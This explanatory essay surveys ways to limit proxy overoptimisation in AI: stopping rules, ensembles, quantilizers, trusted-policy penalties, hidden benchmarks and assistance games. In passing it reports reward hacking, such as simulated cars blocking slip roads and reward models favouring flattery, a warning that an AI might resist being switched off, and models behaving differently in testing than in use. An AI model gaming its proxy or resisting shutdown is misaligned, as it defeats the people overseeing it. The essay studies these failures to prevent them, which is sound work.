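In their geometric picture, the agent walks north-east to raise the proxy, while the true reward increases towards the east, 45 degrees away. In the open, each metre raises the proxy by 1 unit. When the agent meets the wall and turns north-north-west, each metre adds only 0.38. The rule is to stop when the gain per metre drops below the sine of the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. The sine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so the agent stops at the wall, where going further would lower the true reward.

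With the better proxy, pointing 15 degrees north of east, the agent would follow the wall the other way and gain 0.13 per metre. That is less than 0.26, the sine of 15 degrees, so the rule stops the agent again, even though the true reward would have kept rising. The rule allows for the worst case because the designer knows only that the target lies within 15 degrees of the proxy. If the target lay 15 degrees to the other side, following the wall would have lowered the true reward.

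The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Most experiments had shown no fall even without the rule, so much of this loss was unnecessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, perhaps from asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. Setting the limit too high only makes the agent stop too soon, but setting it too low removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as with no rule at all.

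Neth discusses a simpler version, stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This doesn't require calculating any angles, only judging whether the target is rising or falling. But a school that cuts music may not see the harm for ten years, and a school's pupils may be doing worse because a local factory closed rather than because of its exam policy. Someone must also be able to stop, but a ministry may be legally required to continue its exams, and Neth warns that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

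### Replacing the proxy as it wears out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted features concerns a fixed proxy, but they also examined what happens if a person keeps changing it. At regular intervals, the person identifies the feature where extra resources would currently do the most good and the one where they would do the least. She then has the machine trade only between those two.

Suppose their recommendation website, where the squares of the four features can total at most 100, starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being:

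| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading diversity for revenue | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After trading well-being for engagement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The last row is the best possible state, which the fixed proxy missed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the method always approaches a best state if the compactness condition holds and returns diminish in the right way. The machine must also work slowly enough for the person to keep up, and must keep accepting new instructions. Holding the other features fixed is important because otherwise a wasteful machine could destroy a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

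Neth objects that the designer has to know how much good each feature would do at each stage, which means measuring every feature and the true utility. People use proxies because they can't do that. The machine must also avoid disturbing features that perhaps nobody can measure.

The objection is less damaging when the target is expensive to measure rather than impossible. A school can't afford to have inspectors watch every lesson, but it could invite them once every three years and use their findings to change its weekly measures. This method doesn't help with a feature that even inspectors can't assess. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent proxy failure.

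### Asking several proxies at once

Suppose three reward models score two chatbot answers. The first answer gets 9, 9 and 2, and the second gets 6 from all three. The first has the higher average, but the disagreement suggests that its high scores may come from a flaw in two of the models. A cautious designer could rank answers by their lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement, and either rule could favour the second answer.

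Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that a group of reward models almost always did better than a single one. They tested two cautious rules for combining the models' scores, one that took the lowest score and one that reduced the average when the models disagreed. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither rule led to overoptimisation, but plain averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

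Because running several large models takes a lot of computing power, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a single reward model with three separate outputs, and reports that this also reduces the fall in the target score. Both sets of experiments used another reward model as the target, as Gao and colleagues had done.

Using several proxies helps most when their errors differ. If all three reward models were trained on ratings from people who enjoy flattery, all three will score a flattering answer highly, and their agreement will look reassuring. Neth points out more generally that every proxy in a set can leave out the same thing. Adding more proxies like these would make the designer more confident without improving the answers.

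### Optimising less hard

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder alternative to a system that always picks the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the **quantilizer**, ranks ordinary actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top share, such as the top tenth.

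Suppose traders ordinarily choose among 1,000 plans, each equally likely. The most profitable one earns $5 million but causes a crash that costs other people $500 million. The figures below are expected values in millions of dollars.

| How the system picks a plan | Profit | Damage | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At random from the top half | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
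| At random from the top tenth | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| The most profitable plan | 5.0 | 500.0 | −495.0 |

Choosing from the top tenth of plans makes any given plan at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected damage can grow at most tenfold, even if nobody knows which plan is dangerous. But the designer has to choose the share, and here the top half is better than ordinary trading while the top tenth is worse. Picking the right share requires some idea of how much damage ordinary actions do.

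Repeated draws also weaken the protection. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one crash. It also won't choose a brilliant and harmless plan that no trader would think of.

Another approach lets the system optimise a proxy but penalises it for straying from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that people usually choose a proxy because it works under familiar conditions. With human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But in a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it hardly moved.

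Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

improvement in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − *r*²) × distance from the trusted policy) ÷ *r*

The gains are in standard deviations under the trusted policy, and the distance is the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If *r* is 0.8, the square root in the formula is 0.6. A new policy that gains 0.4 on the proxy at a distance of 0.5 must then improve the true reward by at least 0.125. For a policy that gains 0.55 at a distance of 1, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

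Developers of language models already penalise a system when its actions differ from those of the original model. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy gave only slightly less insulin each time than the trusted policy, but it left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single answers, the two comparisons are equivalent, and the new method differs only in penalising unusual answers more steeply.

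The table gives the true reward in five tests. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
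| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every test, unrestricted optimisation did much worse than the trusted policy, while optimisation with the new penalty did better. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The new penalty closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the trusted policy and those trained on the true reward in the traffic and blood sugar tests, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic test, where the proxy omitted the political cost of decisions.

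These results also come from the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required looking at the true reward. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires knowing *r*. The method also needs a trusted policy worth staying close to. In a hospital that has always neglected pain relief, a system that stays close to normal practice will tend to neglect it too.

### Hiding, mixing and drawing lots

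People read the rules and look for loopholes in a way that machines optimising a proxy don't, at least in the models above. When the proxy is a rule for people, its designer can also control what they know about it. Manheim describes several ways to do this.

Keeping a measure secret makes it harder to game. Some AI benchmarks use hidden test sets, where the organisers publish a few sample questions and keep the rest private so that the answers can't leak into training data from a public website. Manheim notes that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what earns a reward, and that it works best for a measure used once and then changed, as when schools set new exam papers each year. Even then, knowing the usual types of question is an advantage. For example, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions without seeing the hidden ones.

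Another drawback of keeping a benchmark secret is that outsiders have to trust its owners to find broken tasks. OpenAI's engineers could find the ones in SWE-bench Verified because they could examine the tasks.

**Diversification** means using several measures that cover different parts of the goal. Even a rough measure of art, such as the hours pupils spend on it, gives a head teacher some reason not to abolish art lessons. But more exams take more time away from lessons, and testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils who cheat in all of them.

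Randomisation can achieve some of the same effect with less measurement. Suppose a ministry wants to examine reading, maths and four other subjects. It could test reading and maths every year and draw one of the other four by lot after the teaching has ended, giving it four times its normal weight. On average, a school that neglected art would lose as many marks as if all six subjects were tested, but pupils would sit only three exams. A school with an excellent art department might still feel cheated in a year when science was drawn, and Manheim warns that apparent unfairness can reduce people's motivation.

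The ministry could also choose some of the weights after seeing the results, and announce in advance that it may discard any measure schools have gamed. But officials could then favour their friends. Manheim suggests leaving the choice to someone who isn't directly involved, or fixing a random procedure beforehand.

Finally, a manager can reward people for reaching a standard instead of getting the highest possible score. A salesman who has earned his bonus has less reason to harass customers. But limits can become targets too. Manheim cites a rule that capped airline crews' working hours. Airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

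### Keeping the goal uncertain

All these methods give the system or the person a definite score to raise. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) traces the problem to incomplete or incorrect incentives used to specify what a system should do. An **assistance game** avoids treating such an incentive as final. A person and a machine both work towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it from what she says and does.

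Suppose a household robot could clear its owner's desk. It calculates an 80 per cent chance that she would like this, which would be worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance that the papers are in an order she needs, in which case clearing them would be worth −20. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0. The expected values are:

clearing the desk without asking = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

asking first, if she always answers correctly = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

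The robot does better by asking, because it learns something about the goal from her answer. For the same reason, it would have grounds to let her switch it off. A robot with a fixed instruction to keep surfaces clear would have no reason to do either.

The result depends on the robot's model of its owner. If it calculates that she gives the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, asking is worth only 3.2, so it clears the desk without consulting her. That is a mistake if she knows exactly what she wants. And if the robot has wrongly ruled out the possibility that the papers are in order, it has no reason to ask.

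Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that watching her for longer can't by itself correct the robot's model. Neth argues that learning someone's preferences is no easier than constructing a proxy for them. That seems right for a complete set of preferences, but a robot that only needs to know about one desk can ask her. Uncertainty is most useful when the system can tell which questions matter and the person can answer them.

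The owner may also have a husband who hates the mess. If she says no and he says yes, the robot can model both of them perfectly and still not know what to do.

### Saying what the score is for

The couple's disagreement is a specification problem, while nearly all the methods above address a measurement problem. Stopping early, replacing or combining proxies, quantilizers, penalties for straying, secrecy and randomisation all assume that some outcome really would be better, even if nobody can write it down. At the village fair, secrecy and randomisation could stop the cooks from bribing the tasters, but they couldn't show whether the best meal is the tastiest or the cheapest. An assistance game helps when a person has a goal she hasn't fully described, but not when several people want different things.

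Manheim treats incoherent or conflicting goals as a separate fault in a measure, and recommends structured discussion and compromise. He thinks using an incoherent measure based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing. Combining several measures can be a compromise between people with different aims, though the weights given to each measure may hide their disagreement.

Anyone who publishes a score can at least state the choices behind it. A report on a medical assistant could name the tasks in the test, how much harm each kind of error does, and the patients the assistant is meant to serve. If the report counted missed harmful drug combinations and false alarms separately, each hospital could decide how much weight to give them, whereas a single total would use weights that someone else chose. If the report said that all the test cases were adults, a children's hospital would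 know to run its own test.

Naming the tasks tells developers what to aim at, which seems to conflict with secrecy. The organisers can reduce the conflict by publishing the kinds of task and how heavily each kind of error counts, while hiding the questions. They still have to decide what to include, and a hospital manager in a hurry may read only the headline number. Publishing the weights also does not settle who should choose them, and that requires a procedure for handling disagreement.

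Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, want AI oversight to rely less on scores and more on learning and inquiry. They argue that the people who test AI systems work under the same competitive pressures as the people who build them, so a model may behave quite differently in use than in testing. They also think AI makes Goodhart's law worse. A teacher has to work out how to teach to a test and may not bother, but a benchmark can feed directly into the reward that shapes a model.

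Their diagnosis fits much of the evidence on benchmarks. But they overstate how automatic the process is when they write that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. Taking a test doesn't normally change a model's parameters. A developer has to choose to train the model on the results or on similar tasks.

Inquiry can also find things that a score was never designed to record. An investigator who spent a week on a ward might learn that nurses had stopped reading the assistant's warnings, or that patients with strong accents had given up using it. Hearing about these outcomes could change the hospital's view of what a good assistant does, so inquiry can help with a specification problem as well as a measurement problem. But inquiry is slow, two investigators may come back with different accounts, and a hospital can prepare for a visit just as a developer can prepare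 for a test.
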